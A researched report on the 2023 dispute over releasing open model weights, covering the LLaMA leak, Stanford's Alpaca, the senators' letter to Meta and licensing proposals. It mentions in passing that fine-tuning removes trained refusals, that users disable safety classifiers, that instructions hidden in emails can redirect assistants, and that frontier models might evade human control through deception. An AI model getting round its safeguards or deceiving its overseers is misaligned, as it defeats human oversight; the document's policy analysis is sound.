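# The 2023 reports and letters urging restraint on open-sourcing highly capable AI models, and the replies to them

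## Model weights and the LLaMA leak, February to March 2023

In 2023 researchers, companies and politicians argued over whether developers should let anyone download the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models. The argument intensified in March, when LLaMA, a language model built by Facebook's owner Meta, leaked onto the internet. Over the following months two US senators, several institutes that study AI governance and campaigners wanted developers to keep the most capable models off the open internet, or to release them only after a risk assessment or under a government licence. Developers, academics and civil-society groups replied with letters, the best known of which is the Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness of 31 October 2023. Most of the writers on both sides assumed that their readers knew what a model consists of and how developers share one.

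### What model weights are

A language model writes by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word. Its weights are the numbers it uses to calculate each prediction, and they are set during training. The developer feeds the model text, compares its predictions with the words that actually follow, and adjusts the weights a little each time. The largest version of Meta's LLaMA has 65 billion weights. *LLaMA* (Touvron, Lavril and colleagues, 2023), the paper by the Meta team that built it, puts the training time for that version at about 21 days on 2,048 specialised processors. LLaMA is a foundation model, meaning that its training data are broad enough for people to adapt it to many different tasks.

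Once training ends, a model's weights are a file. *Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) describes such a file as both information, which people can copy and inspect, and a tool, which they can use on a suitable computer. A developer can give people the tool without the information by keeping the file on its own servers and letting users send requests to it, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT. The developer can then see what people ask, block some requests, close the accounts of users who break the rules, and withdraw an ability that turns out to be harmful. Shevlane calls this structured access, a controlled interaction that limits how people use a system and also stops them from escaping the limits by altering or copying it.

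These controls do not apply to someone who holds the weights. That person can run the model on their own machine, where the developer cannot monitor it, give copies to others, and switch off filters around the model. Stability AI, a London company, included a safety classifier in its image generator Stable Diffusion to remove unwanted pictures, and told users in *Stable Diffusion Public Release* that they could readily adjust the classifier's settings.

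People who have the weights can also fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a small set of examples to change its behaviour. A chatbot refuses dangerous requests largely because it was trained to, and further training can undo this. Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) wrote in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, a report from the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute, that no method then existed to prevent this reliably. They added that fine-tuning can also give a model harmful abilities that it lacked when the developer tested it. But fine-tuning is also much of the reason researchers and small companies want weights, since it lets them build on a model they could not afford to train.

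Shevlane thought a developer could not publish only the harmless part of a system, and gave the example of DialoGPT, a Microsoft chatbot. Its developers worried about offensive output, so they published the model but withheld the last piece of code needed to produce text. Users either could not generate any text or found substitute code online and had a working chatbot.

Release is also permanent. If someone finds a serious flaw in a hosted model, the developer can correct it for every user at once. The developer of a downloadable model can publish a corrected version, but Seger and colleagues noted that nobody has to install it, and that people who want to exploit the flaw have a reason not to. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), an expert review, likewise states that there is no way to recall every copy.

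### From closed to open release

In February 2023, the month Meta announced LLaMA, *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) arranged developers' options for releasing a model on a scale of six levels. Irene Solaiman worked at Hugging Face, a company whose website hosts models for download. She drew her examples from systems announced between 2018 and 2022.

| Level | What outsiders get | Examples |
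| --- | --- | --- |
| Fully closed | Nothing, or only an announcement | Google's Imagen, DeepMind's Gopher |
| Gradual or staged | More of the system as time passes | OpenAI's GPT-2 |
| Hosted | A website or app for sending requests | Midjourney |
| Cloud or API | A channel through which other programs send requests, sometimes with fine-tuning | OpenAI's GPT-3 |
| Downloadable | The weights, but not every other component, such as the training data | Meta's OPT-175B |
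| Fully open | Every component, including training data and code | EleutherAI's GPT-J, BigScience's BLOOM |

Towards the open end, outsiders can audit and study a system more thoroughly, and the developer has less control over misuse. The second level is a little out of place, since staged release is a timetable more than a kind of access. OpenAI published GPT-2 in four sizes over nine months in 2019, looking for misuse between the steps, and by the end anyone could download it. For the argument of 2023, the important line is between the fourth level and the fifth, because the developer keeps the weights at the levels above it in the table and other people have them at the levels below.

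A developer can also gate the hosted, cloud and downloadable levels by choosing who gets access. It can later revoke access to a hosted system. Solaiman warned that gating a downloadable model is "unreliable as a technical mechanism", because researchers share things with colleagues and the developer cannot monitor this. She still thought gating had some value as a barrier. As a cautionary example, she cited Stable Diffusion, whose weights leaked in 2022, 12 days after Stability AI first offered the model in hosted form.

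### The dispute over "open source"

Most people in the 2023 debate called the publication of weights "open-sourcing". Seger and colleagues used the word to mean making a model's architecture (the design of its calculation) and weights freely available, and explicitly attached no precise conditions about licences. "Open release" is a less contested name for this practice, and a model released this way is an open-weight model.

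Programmers already used "open source" in an older, stricter sense. The Open Source Initiative, a non-profit organisation, maintains the Open Source Definition, under which a software licence may not discriminate against any person, group or field of work. Meta released its next model, Llama 2, in July 2023 and described it as open source. Its licence required any company with 700 million or more monthly users to ask Meta for permission (Fortune, 2023), and a separate policy prohibited certain uses. The Open Source Initiative replied in *Meta’s LLaMa license is not Open Source* that Meta was confusing open source with "resources available to some users under some conditions". The first LLaMA was even further from the definition because its licence forbade all commercial use.

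A harder problem was that the software definition requires a program's source code, in the form a programmer would prefer for making changes, and nobody had settled what that form is for an AI model. Version 1.0 of the Open Source Initiative's Open Source AI Definition, released in 2024, requires a developer to publish the weights, the code for training and running the system, and a description of the training data detailed enough for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. Meta still called its models open source and did not change its licence conditions. In a second statement, *Meta's LLaMa license is still not Open Source*, the Open Source Initiative objected that the Llama 3 licences kept every earlier restriction and added an exclusion of people in the European Union.

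The dispute over the licence matters a good deal to anyone who wants to build a business on Llama, but much less to the question of misuse. Licence terms will not deter someone planning a crime, and the weights work equally well under any terms.

### The leak

Meta announced LLaMA on 24 February 2023, in four sizes of 7, 13, 33 and 65 billion weights. LLaMA was unusually capable for its size. Touvron and colleagues had trained comparatively small models on far more text than was usual, up to 1.4 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), all from publicly available sources. Training such a model takes more computing power than its size would suggest, but running it takes little. The 13-billion version beat OpenAI's GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights, on most benchmarks, and it ran on a single graphics processor. The 65-billion version was competitive with the best models Google and DeepMind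 had described, though it trailed them by a few per cent on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge.

In *Introducing LLaMA* (2023), Meta offered the model's weights for download under a noncommercial research licence to "maintain integrity and prevent misuse". Academics, people in government and civil society, and industrial laboratories could apply, and Meta said it would decide each application separately.

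On Friday 3 March, a week after Meta released LLaMA to approved applicants, someone posted a link to a copy on 4chan, an anonymous message board. The copy was on BitTorrent, a system in which users download files from one another. According to The Verge's *Meta’s powerful AI language model has leaked online*, the engineer Matthew Di Ferrante compared the copy with the official files and found that they matched. Meta did not deny the leak. It said that "some have tried to circumvent the approval process" and stood by its way of releasing models. It also asked GitHub, a site for sharing code, to take down one user's copy for copyright infringement, as reported in Vice's *Facebook’s Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online*. Such a request could work against a website but could do little about BitTorrent, where no central server holds the file.

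Reactions to the leak divided along lines that lasted all year. Jeffrey Ladish, a security researcher, predicted a wave of personalised spam and phishing. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, who study AI and the claims made about it, replied that people had been forecasting malicious use of language models for some time and that there seemed to be no documented cases. Chris Meserole of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, thought Meta had ended up with the worst of both open and closed release. In CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online*, he said LLaMA was still fairly closed to the public but "accessible to every malicious actor that seeks it out". In June two US senators wrote to Meta about the leak and called the company's vetting minimal, according to Senator Josh Hawley's office in *Hawley and Blumenthal Demand Answers from Meta* (2023).

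Meta had not fine-tuned LLaMA for conversation, so it was not a ready-made chatbot. Stella Biderman, the director of the research group EleutherAI, told The Verge that computing power would be the main constraint on who could use it. The size of the largest version supports her view. At the usual precision of two bytes per weight, it takes up about 130 gigabytes, more than the 96 gigabytes of graphics memory in Di Ferrante's workstation. *Beyond Release*, a 2025 paper, makes the general point that a developer may make a system available to everyone while few have the resources or skill to use it.

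Within ten days of the leak, programmers had the smallest version running on small consumer devices. They rounded each weight to four bits, a quarter of the usual size, which cut the 7-billion-parameter model from about 13 gigabytes to under four. By 11 March one of them had it running on a Raspberry Pi, a hobbyist's computer with four gigabytes of memory, at ten seconds per token. Two days later it ran on a Google Pixel phone, as Willison recorded in *Stanford Alpaca, and the acceleration of on-device large language model development*. At first these demonstrations were far too slow for practical use.

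### Alpaca

On 13 March a group at Stanford University showed how little it cost to turn LLaMA into something like a commercial assistant. For *Alpaca*, Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues (2023) started with 175 pairs of instructions and answers that people had written. They gave these as examples to text-davinci-003, one of OpenAI's hosted models, and had it generate 52,000 more for less than $500. They then fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA on the generated pairs, which took three hours on eight processors and cost less than $100.

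In a blind comparison of answers, Alpaca won 90 times and OpenAI's text-davinci-003 won 89. The five student authors did the judging themselves, on a set of everyday tasks such as writing emails, and they acknowledged that the test was limited. Alpaca also made things up more often than text-davinci-003 did. The result therefore does not establish that the two models were equally good, but it does establish that $600 was enough to greatly change how an existing model behaved, which is the finding relevant to safeguards. The fine-tuning used 24 processor-hours, while training the largest LLaMA had taken about a million. That LLaMA is much bigger than the one Stanford used, but the gap gives an idea of how much of the work is already done for someone who has the weights.

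Stanford researchers made Alpaca by fine-tuning LLaMA on answers generated by OpenAI's text-davinci-003, a closed model. OpenAI's terms forbade customers to use its output to build competing systems, which is one reason the researchers restricted Alpaca to academic research. Keeping a model's weights private evidently does not stop others from copying some of its behaviour by training on its answers.

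The Stanford group behind Alpaca put a demonstration of the model online with a content filter and a hidden watermark in its text, but acknowledged that people could get round both once they had model weights of their own. It soon took the demonstration down, citing hosting costs and the inadequacy of the filter. The training recipe and data stayed public, and the group later published, for research use, the numerical difference between Alpaca's weights and LLaMA's. Anyone who already had LLaMA could use this to reconstruct Alpaca.

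### What other developers were doing

OpenAI announced GPT-4 the day after Alpaca appeared. People could use it only through OpenAI's interfaces, and the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gave no details of the model's size, training data or methods, citing competition and safety. Solaiman had already found that since GPT-2 the large companies had mostly closed or restricted their more powerful language models, while the more open systems came from smaller organisations founded on the principle of openness. One of these, EleutherAI, published GPT-NeoX-20B in 2022, which Black, Biderman and colleagues (2022), in *GPT-NeoX-20B*, believed to be the largest model of its type with public weights. Stability AI followed on 22 August 2022 with Stable Diffusion, which ran on most recent home computers, according to Open Future's *Stable Diffusion text to image generator released under an open license*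 (2022). LLaMA was an exception to this pattern because it was a strong model from a very large company that shared the weights, though only with people it had approved.

When OpenAI was founded in 2015, it promised to collaborate freely. Its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, now disowned that policy in an interview with The Verge (Vincent, *OpenAI co-founder on company’s past approach to openly sharing research*): "We were wrong. Flat out, we were wrong." He said competition was, for the moment, a stronger reason than safety for keeping GPT-4 closed. He discussed openness again in a talk that Stanford published in April (Stanford eCorner, *Open-Source vs. Closed-Source AI*, 2023). He said that publishing less capable models was a great thing and guarded against a concentration of power, but that at some level of capability it would become "obviously irresponsible". His example was a model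 that could set up and run a biological research laboratory on its own. He acknowledged that the exact level was open to debate.

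## The senators' letter to Meta, June 2023

On 6 June 2023, three months after the leak, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, asking how the company had assessed the risk of releasing LLaMA. Blumenthal, a Democrat, chaired the Senate subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law, and Hawley was its senior Republican. Three weeks earlier, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had told the same subcommittee that he agreed with calls for a new agency to regulate AI. The Office of Senator Richard Blumenthal (2023) published the letter with its footnotes, so readers can check most of the senators' examples.

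### The argument about control

Early in the letter, the senators acknowledged benefits of open release, calling open-source software and open data "an extraordinary resource for furthering science". They accepted that outsiders who have a full model can find and fix its weaknesses and do research that closed systems such as GPT-4 and Google's Bard do not readily allow. They also wrote that concentrating AI expertise in a few companies could stifle innovation and entrench dominant firms.

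The senators weighed these benefits against the loss of control over the model. They argued that a company that keeps a model on its own servers can change it when people abuse it, whereas LLaMA would "always be available to bad actors". They limited the claim to "this stage of technology's development", which leaves open the possibility of better safeguards in downloadable models later.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, made the same argument to the subcommittee on 25 July. He said that a released model is "entirely out of your hands", according to the official U.S. Senate record, *Senate Hearing 118-108*. Anthropic sells access to closed models, so he had a commercial interest in the argument. Unlike the senators, he conceded that the risks of the open models released so far were "relatively limited". He worried about what larger ones would be able to do in two or three years.

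The technical claim is correct, but it does not establish how much abuse the developers of closed models prevent, or how much harm people were doing with LLaMA. The senators relied on examples for that.

### The examples of abuse

The senators began with Stable Diffusion, the downloadable image generator. They wrote that people had used it to make violent and sexual images, including pornographic deepfakes of real people, "which disproportionately feature women 96% of the time". The example is relevant to open release because anyone who runs the model can switch off its safety classifier, but the figure is wrong. The senators' footnote leads to an article about a 2019 study by Deeptrace, an Amsterdam security company. Deeptrace counted nearly 15,000 deepfake videos online, almost three years before Stable Diffusion came out, and found that 96% of them were pornographic (Fortune, 2019). The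 senators were right that the victims were disproportionately women, since Quartz reported that women were the subjects of virtually all the pornographic videos in the study.

Blumenthal gave a better example at the July hearing, saying that a group of people had made a version of Stable Diffusion specifically to create nonconsensual sexual material. Outsiders can do this to a model only if they have its weights or if the developer lets them retrain it.

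The senators next cited ChatGPT, which people had misused for malware, phishing, financial fraud and obscene content involving children. ChatGPT is closed, so these cases show that a developer's control does not prevent abuse. The senators seem to have reasoned that if people can abuse even a closed model, they can abuse an open one more easily. That is plausible, but it needs a comparison of the two kinds of model, which the senators did not offer.

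Only two of the examples of use involved LLaMA itself, and both are weak. One was that people had used it to write profiles and messages for the dating app Tinder. The senators' source was Vice's *People Trying to Use Facebook’s Leaked AI to Improve Their Tinder Matches*, which describes a fairly basic chatbot that an engineer had built on the leaked model. Users had to paste its suggestions into Tinder by hand, and it had trouble producing flirtatious messages. Vice's reporter also tried GPT-4, a closed model, which did the task better.

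The other was Alpaca, Stanford's fine-tuned version of LLaMA. The senators wrote that Stanford had taken it down "over providing incorrect information and troubling responses". They left out the cost of hosting it, although the Gizmodo article they cited was headlined *Stanford Researchers Take Down Alpaca AI Due to ‘Hallucinations’ and Rising Costs*. Closing a faulty demonstration is not a case of abuse, but it does illustrate the senators' point about control, because the source code remained available after the hosted version was taken down, as The Stanford Daily's *How Stanford researchers attempted to make a new ChatGPT* (2023) noted.

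### The refusal test

The senators also wrote that ChatGPT refused a request to "write a note pretending to be someone's son asking for money", while LLaMA wrote the note. They added that LLaMA would give answers involving self-harm, crime and antisemitism. They cited no source for the comparison.

LLaMA was a base model, which Meta had not fine-tuned to refuse requests, whereas ChatGPT was a finished product that OpenAI had trained to refuse some of them. A base model given the opening of a begging letter will usually continue it. Meta AI's *LLaMA Model Card*, the technical summary that accompanied the model, warned that LLaMA had "not been trained with human feedback" and could therefore produce toxic or offensive content. It also warned developers not to build products on LLaMA without evaluating the risks further.

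So the difference between the two responses came mostly from this extra training. The same difference would have existed if Meta had kept LLaMA on its own servers, and a company can also publish the weights of a model that refuses. The comparison does show that Meta released a model with no trained refusals. Refusals may not have added much protection, because people who have the weights can train them away. To learn something about open release, the senators would have needed to know how much work it takes to remove refusals from a downloadable model, and researchers only began publishing measurements of that in the autumn.

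### The charge against Meta

The senators wrote that Meta "appears to have failed to conduct any meaningful risk assessment" before releasing LLaMA. They also argued that Meta should have known the model would spread well beyond the researchers it approved. They had good grounds for the second charge, given Solaiman's warning about gated downloads and the Stable Diffusion leak of 2022.

The published risk assessment is thin, though it covers more than the "technical measurements of bias" the senators mentioned. Touvron and colleagues had LLaMA complete about 100,000 prompts and scored the results for toxicity, which was highest in the largest model. They also tested for stereotypes and truthfulness. The largest model gave truthful answers to 57% of a set of questions designed to draw out common falsehoods. The researchers acknowledged that such tests were "not sufficient to fully understand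 the risks". All of the tests measure what the model writes in ordinary use. The paper does not assess whether LLaMA would help someone commit fraud or write malware, or what would happen if the weights leaked.

The senators found it stunning that Meta appeared not to have considered the ethics of its "public release". The model card's "Ethical considerations" section covers offensive training data, false statements and unsuitable uses, but not the consequences of release, so the senators' charge holds for what Meta published. They could not know whether the company had made an assessment and kept it private, and they asked.

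The senators also contrasted Meta's documents with the fuller ones OpenAI had issued for ChatGPT and GPT-4. OpenAI had written more about hazards, but Meta had been more open about how its models were made. Touvron and colleagues listed LLaMA's data sources and the share of each, while OpenAI had kept GPT-4's data sources secret.

### The nine questions

The letter ended with nine questions and asked Meta to answer them by 15 June, nine days later. The first three were about LLaMA. The senators asked what assessment Meta had made of the model reaching people it had not approved, how many researchers it had approved and by what criteria, and whom it had consulted. They also asked what Meta had done since the leak to track misuse, including spam and fraud on its own platforms, and what steps it had taken in training to prevent abuse.

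Questions 4 to 7 were about policy. In question 4, the senators asked whether the leak had led Meta to change its practices. In question 5, they asked whether Meta had considered alternatives, "such as providing access through an API" or letting researchers run the model in a restricted environment that Meta controlled. They also asked under what conditions Meta considered it "necessary to provide full access". The alternatives are close to Shevlane's structured access, and would have met some of the research needs the senators had recognised, but not the needs of people who want to build on a model independently.

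In Question 6, the senators asked whether Meta had guidelines for keeping some models from the public, "for example limiting access when a model is highly capable" at particular tasks, "or based on the model's parameter size", meaning its number of weights. One of LLaMA's smaller versions had outperformed the far larger GPT-3, so a limit based on size could have blocked the weaker model and allowed the stronger one. A limit based on capability avoids this problem but requires good tests. Amodei said at the July hearing that without a way to measure the risks, regulation would be "a rubber stamp". In Question 7, the senators asked how Meta evaluates risk before any public release, and whether it would publish something like the system card for GPT-4, OpenAI's account of that model's hazards.

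The last two questions concerned privacy, particularly whether Meta had trained LLaMA on its users' posts. The LLaMA paper lists only public sources. Web crawls made up 82% of the data, and the rest came from code, Wikipedia, books, scientific papers and a question-and-answer site. Meta's practice had changed by Llama 4, whose training data included public Instagram and Facebook posts and people's conversations with Meta's assistant, according to Stanford CRFM's *Meta Transparency Report*.

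Meta had no legal duty to answer the letter, but Blumenthal and Hawley could pressure the company by calling hearings and drafting legislation. They also reminded Zuckerberg that Meta was already under a consent decree, a binding settlement, with the Federal Trade Commission.

No reply to the nine questions appears to be public. Zuckerberg declined to comment to the news site VentureBeat, but at a staff meeting that week he reaffirmed Meta's "commitment to an open science-based approach to AI research".

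### The reaction

The people VentureBeat interviewed about the letter were mostly hostile to it. Adam Thierer, an analyst at the R Street Institute, a think tank, called it a "nasty gram" and an example of the "politics of intimidation". He acknowledged that the senators had not said they would regulate Meta, but he thought the letter implied an "or else". He expected legislators to next pressure the companies that host open models or do business with their developers, which he described as "regulating open source without formally regulating open source".

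The letter's wording gives the charge of intimidation some support. The senators asked Meta "what changes it plans to make after this matter", which assumes that Meta should make some. But legislators ordinarily ask companies in public how they handle risks, and these two had presented the case for openness fairly. It is also hard to call the letter effective intimidation, since Meta went on to release more. A small developer without Meta's lawyers might have been easier to intimidate, though Thierer did not cite one.

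William Falcon, the chief executive of Lightning AI, went further and said it "almost feels like OpenAI and Congress are working together". He offered no evidence, and the senators' own warning about entrenched incumbents makes the idea less plausible. Vipul Ved Prakash, who had helped build a widely used anti-spam system, said spammers would not bother with LLaMA because they had much cheaper ways to write their messages. He had a stake in the outcome, since his company, Together, was leading a project to reproduce LLaMA's training data. His objection is a reasonable answer to the senators' worry about bulk spam, but it is weaker against fraud aimed at one person, such as the note from a supposed son, where a convincing message is worth more to the sender.

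Christopher Manning, the director of Stanford's AI laboratory, accepted that people could use LLaMA for disinformation and spam, and he wanted government and researchers to develop rules for large models. But he did not consider LLaMA's release "an unacceptable risk", because it was less capable than the largest closed models and not dramatically bigger than models already public. He thought it was often better to regulate the use of a technology than access to it.

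Manning also pointed out that an institute backed by the government of the United Arab Emirates had just released a better model, and concluded that LLaMA's release had made little difference to the pace of events. The leak could still have had an effect in the months before the new model came out. But by June, developers outside the United States were also releasing models like the one the senators were asking Meta about, and Congress had no obvious way of stopping them.

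### Llama 2

A week after the letter, VentureBeat reported that Meta was preparing to let businesses use the next version of LLaMA. On 18 July Meta (2023) announced Llama 2, free for research and commercial use, with Microsoft as its preferred partner. Axios' *Meta releases latest AI model for commercial use* (2023) quoted a company statement saying that open models could benefit everyone, "not just a handful of big companies". The senators had raised the same concern about competition.

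Meta published much more about safety with Llama 2. In a section of the technical paper, *Llama 2* (2023), on "responsible release", Meta's researchers acknowledged that "not everyone who uses AI models has good intentions" and argued that collaboration would make the models safer. An acceptable use policy banned uses including malware, fraud and disinformation, as the extracts in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024) show. Meta's *Responsible Use Guide* left much of the risk assessment to the developers who would build on the model, advising them to judge the risks of models "according to how they will be used".

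These documents partly addressed the senators' complaint about sparse information. They did little about control, because Meta was again releasing the weights. Meta had also, in practice, answered question 5 by offering downloads rather than access through its own interface.

At the July hearing, a week after the release, Blumenthal said the second version "had more documentation of its safety work", but he suspected that business decisions were driving Meta's agenda. It is unclear how much of the documentation the letter prompted. Six weeks is very little time to train, test and document such a model, so most of the work was probably under way before the senators wrote. Meta was also courting business customers, which gave it its own reasons to explain how to use the model safely.

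The letter did not slow open release, at Meta or elsewhere. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) reports that the number of open-weight models has since grown faster than the number of closed ones, and that Google and OpenAI have released some of their own. In the letter, senators from both parties said that a developer should assess the risks of a release beforehand and answer for a leak it could have foreseen, but they did not propose a rule that could have slowed releases. They proposed a licensing framework for AI developers in September 2023.

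## Calls to license powerful models and the objections, May to September 2023

On 16 May 2023, three weeks before Blumenthal and Hawley wrote to Meta, Senator John Kennedy asked the witnesses at a hearing how they would regulate AI. Sam Altman of OpenAI answered that he would create an agency that "licenses any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and can take the licence away, according to Fox News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman invites federal regulation on artificial intelligence* (2023). He also wanted developers to test models before releasing them, according to DW's *ChatGPT chief urges AI regulation in US Senate testimony*. The law firm Pillsbury named three Democrats (Richard Durbin, Peter Welch and Cory Booker) and one Republican (Lindsey Graham) among the senators who backed a new agency at the hearing.

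A closed developer such as OpenAI could switch off a model that lost its licence, but downloaded copies of an open model would keep working. A licensing agency could therefore effectively control an open model only by deciding whether to allow its release.

### The argument of *Frontier AI Regulation*

In July, *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) set out a detailed case for rules of this kind for frontier models, which it defined as highly capable foundation models that could have capabilities dangerous enough to threaten public safety. These included capabilities such as helping a non-expert make a new biological or chemical weapon, mounting catastrophic cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. Seven of the 24 authors, including three of the six lead authors, listed OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Microsoft as an affiliation. Most of the others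 worked at universities and policy institutes. According to a note on the first page, being an author did not mean agreeing with every claim.

The word "could" in the definition matters because most of the proposed rules would apply before anyone knew whether a model was dangerous. The group did not think any model then in use met the description, but it advised regulators to assume the next generation might. It suggested a compute threshold of 10²⁶ floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual calculations a computer performs during training, as a simple first test. The largest LLaMA used an estimated 5.5 × 10²³ FLOP, roughly a two-hundredth of the threshold, based on the common rule of thumb of six operations per weight for each token of training text.

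Anderljung and colleagues argued that three problems make such models hard to regulate, one of which they called the unexpected capabilities problem. A model's average error in predicting text falls fairly smoothly as developers add computing power and data, but its ability at a particular task, such as unscrambling words or answering questions in Persian, can improve suddenly. They acknowledged that researchers disagreed about this. Users also discover abilities after release, by fine-tuning a model, connecting it to tools such as a search engine, or just telling it to reason step by step. A developer's tests can therefore miss important abilities.

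The deployment safety problem is that developers cannot reliably prevent misuse of a model once it is in use. Users had found prompts that got around the refusals a model had been trained to give, and an attacker could hide instructions in an email for an AI assistant to follow. Developers often cannot tell a harmful request from a harmless one, since a company and a propagandist may ask for nearly the same text.

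The proliferation problem is the most relevant to open release. Training a leading model cost tens of millions of dollars in 2023, while running one cost far less. Many more people could therefore misuse a dangerous model than could build one. They might get it if its developer published it, someone stole it, or another developer reproduced it. Anderljung and colleagues gave five examples of how quickly models had spread in these ways.

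| Original model | What followed | Time | How it spread |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| StyleGAN, Nvidia's generator of realistic faces | Fake social media accounts using its pictures | Immediate | Nvidia published the model |
| LLaMA | Copies of the weights on several websites | About a week | Someone leaked it |
| ChatGPT | Alpaca | About three months | Stanford researchers trained LLaMA on answers from another OpenAI model |
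| GPT-3 | DeepMind's Gopher | About seven months | A rival company trained a better model |
| AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's predictor of protein structures | OpenFold | About two years | Other researchers rebuilt it and published the result |

They warned that these cases were not necessarily typical, and the cases also differ from one another. Only StyleGAN and LLaMA spread because their developers had let the weights out. With Gopher, the capability passed from one large company to another, and the public got no access. Alpaca was an imitation, and according to a note in the paper, this method fails to match the larger model. A ban on releasing weights would have stopped Nvidia and Meta and forced the Stanford group to fine-tune a different model, but it would not have prevented Gopher or OpenFold. If these examples are a guide, withholding weights delays the spread of a capability by a few months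 to about two years.

### Their advice on open release

Anderljung and colleagues thought open release could be an important public good because it lowers costs, lets academics study large models and helps the public hold developers to account. For frontier models, however, they wrote that it "may be prudent" to wait until the developer can show that safe deployment is feasible. They compared this with how security researchers keep a flaw secret until the affected company has had time to fix it. The comparison is imperfect because a software company can usually write a patch in weeks or months, whereas nobody in 2023 knew how to make a downloadable model that users could not turn to harm, so the wait might be indefinite.

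"Frontier AI Regulation" proposed that developers assess each model's risk and follow set rules for its release. If severe harm was extremely unlikely, even after other people had improved the model, the frontier rules would add no restrictions, and the developer could publish the weights. If the tests found no severe risks but left serious doubt, the developer might keep the weights from high-risk parties and monitor the model's use for perhaps 12 months. If the tests found some severe risks but also some safe uses, the developer should check customers' identities, limit fine-tuning and monitor use closely. This rule implicitly excludes open release, because a developer who has published the weights can do none of these things. If nobody could reduce a model's severe risks, the developer should not release it and should consider deleting it.

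The group also noticed that someone could get around any compute threshold by downloading an open model trained with slightly less compute and training it past the threshold. They suggested minimal requirements for publishing models trained with a tenth or even a hundredth of the threshold amount. A hundredth would be 10²⁴ FLOP, less than twice the compute used to train the largest LLaMA. Open developers would then have come under the rules at much lower levels of compute than closed ones.

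One of their conditions, which favours open developers, is that a capability should count as dangerous only if having the model makes harm significantly more likely than it was without the model. Later critics of restraint developed this idea under the name of marginal risk.

### Two kinds of licence

Anderljung and colleagues doubted that voluntary standards would be enough, so they considered an authority with the power to fine developers and, beyond that, licensing. A deployment licence would work roughly like approval for a new medicine, with the developer showing that the model met safety standards before releasing it widely. A development licence would apply before training, and its conditions might include protection against theft and a risk assessment. Their reasons for adding a development licence were that a thief can take the weights before release, companies test and use models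 internally, and some models may never be meant for the public. They pointed out that the United States already requires special certificates for experimental aircraft and registration for most people who keep certain dangerous pathogens.

The deployment licence is the main obstacle for someone who wants to publish weights, because publication is the widest form of deployment. A requirement to guard the weights would still make sense for an open developer, but only until the tests were finished.

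The group wrote that licensing the models of 2023 could burden developers out of proportion to the risks, and that licences were justified only for the most dangerous activities, where other rules seemed inadequate. It also quoted a blunter view from Jason Matheny, head of the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, who wanted the government to be able to bar models above a certain size and capability from being freely shared around the world.

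### What witnesses told the Senate in July

By the 25 July hearing, Blumenthal wanted to license companies doing high-risk AI development and have outsiders test their models. According to the official record, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2024), all three witnesses supported some form of control before release. None of them spoke for developers of open models.

Yoshua Bengio, one of the researchers behind modern AI, made the most direct proposal about open release. Worried about elections, he said that training a large model might cost $100 million, but that anyone could cheaply adapt a published one to a task such as trolling people online. At first he told the senators that he did not know how to fix this. When Blumenthal asked for suggestions, he said that an immediate fix was to "avoid releasing more of these pretrained large models", and that government could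 bring this about because very few companies could train them. Later in the hearing he proposed something milder, which would still allow some large models to be released. According to a summary from the senator's office, *Blumenthal Questions Anthropic CEO and Academic Leaders*, Bengio wanted the government to define which capabilities are of concern, keep updating the definition, and make sure that developers evaluate future models carefully before releasing them.

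Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, testified without proposing a specific rule for open models, but two of his proposals would have severely affected them. He wanted developers to recall any system that broke the rules, for instance by helping terrorists build biological weapons, and to include a kill switch that would shut a system down if it broke into other computers or copied itself. A company cannot recall or shut down copies on other people's machines, and Russell told the senators that difficulty was no excuse for failing to comply.

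Amodei of Anthropic said that the growth of open models was on "a very dangerous path". His main reason was that AI might help people misuse biology. Anthropic and biosecurity experts had studied this risk for six months and found that existing tools could supply some of the specialist knowledge needed to make a biological weapon, though incompletely and unreliably. He saw a substantial risk that models would supply all the missing steps within two to three years. His opening statement contained no measurements, so the senators had little basis for judging the forecast.

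He also admitted that the science of testing was in its infancy, and that developers could not easily find all of a model's bad behaviour without first deploying it broadly. This complicates any licensing scheme, especially for open models. If broad deployment reveals bad behaviour in a hosted model, the company can still correct or withdraw it, but the developer of an open model no longer can.

Blumenthal acknowledged that access to AI is good for research, but said open models "can create risks just because they are open". Hawley was more worried about one, two or three corporations controlling AI, which he called "the true nightmare" and which the critics of licensing also feared.

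### The Blumenthal-Hawley framework

In September Senator Blumenthal's office published the two senators' outline for a law, titled *Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act*. The senators introduced bills later. Under the outline, companies developing "sophisticated general-purpose A.I. models (e.g., GPT-4)", or models for high-risk uses such as facial recognition, would have to register with an independent oversight body, which could audit them. To get a licence, they would need programmes for managing risk, testing models before deployment, governing their data and reporting harmful incidents. The outline does not mention open source or model weights, so its effect on a developer who wants to publish weights depends on how each condition would work in practice.

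Registration would be easy for a company like Meta, which already publishes much of the relevant information. The duty would fall on whoever develops a model, whether or not they release it, so the scheme is closer to a licence to develop models than a licence to deploy them. It is less clear who else would need to register. A small firm that fine-tunes a downloaded model for facial recognition appears to be developing a model for a high-risk use, and might need a licence. A group of volunteers or a university laboratory might not have to register, because it may not count as a company.

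An open developer can also test a model before publishing it. The senators did not specify what result would make a developer lose its licence, or whether the tests should cover what the model could do after other people modify it. The answer to the second question could determine whether developers can still release models openly. If testers examine only the model as the company built it, its trained refusals count in its favour even though users can remove them. If they fine-tune it first, as an attacker would, the same model might pass when a company hosts it but fail when the company wants to publish it.

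Incident reporting would be less informative for an open model. A company that hosts a model can search its own records for abuse, but one that has released its model learns only what users, victims and journalists report. It could meet the condition by collecting these reports, but could not stop the abuse they described.

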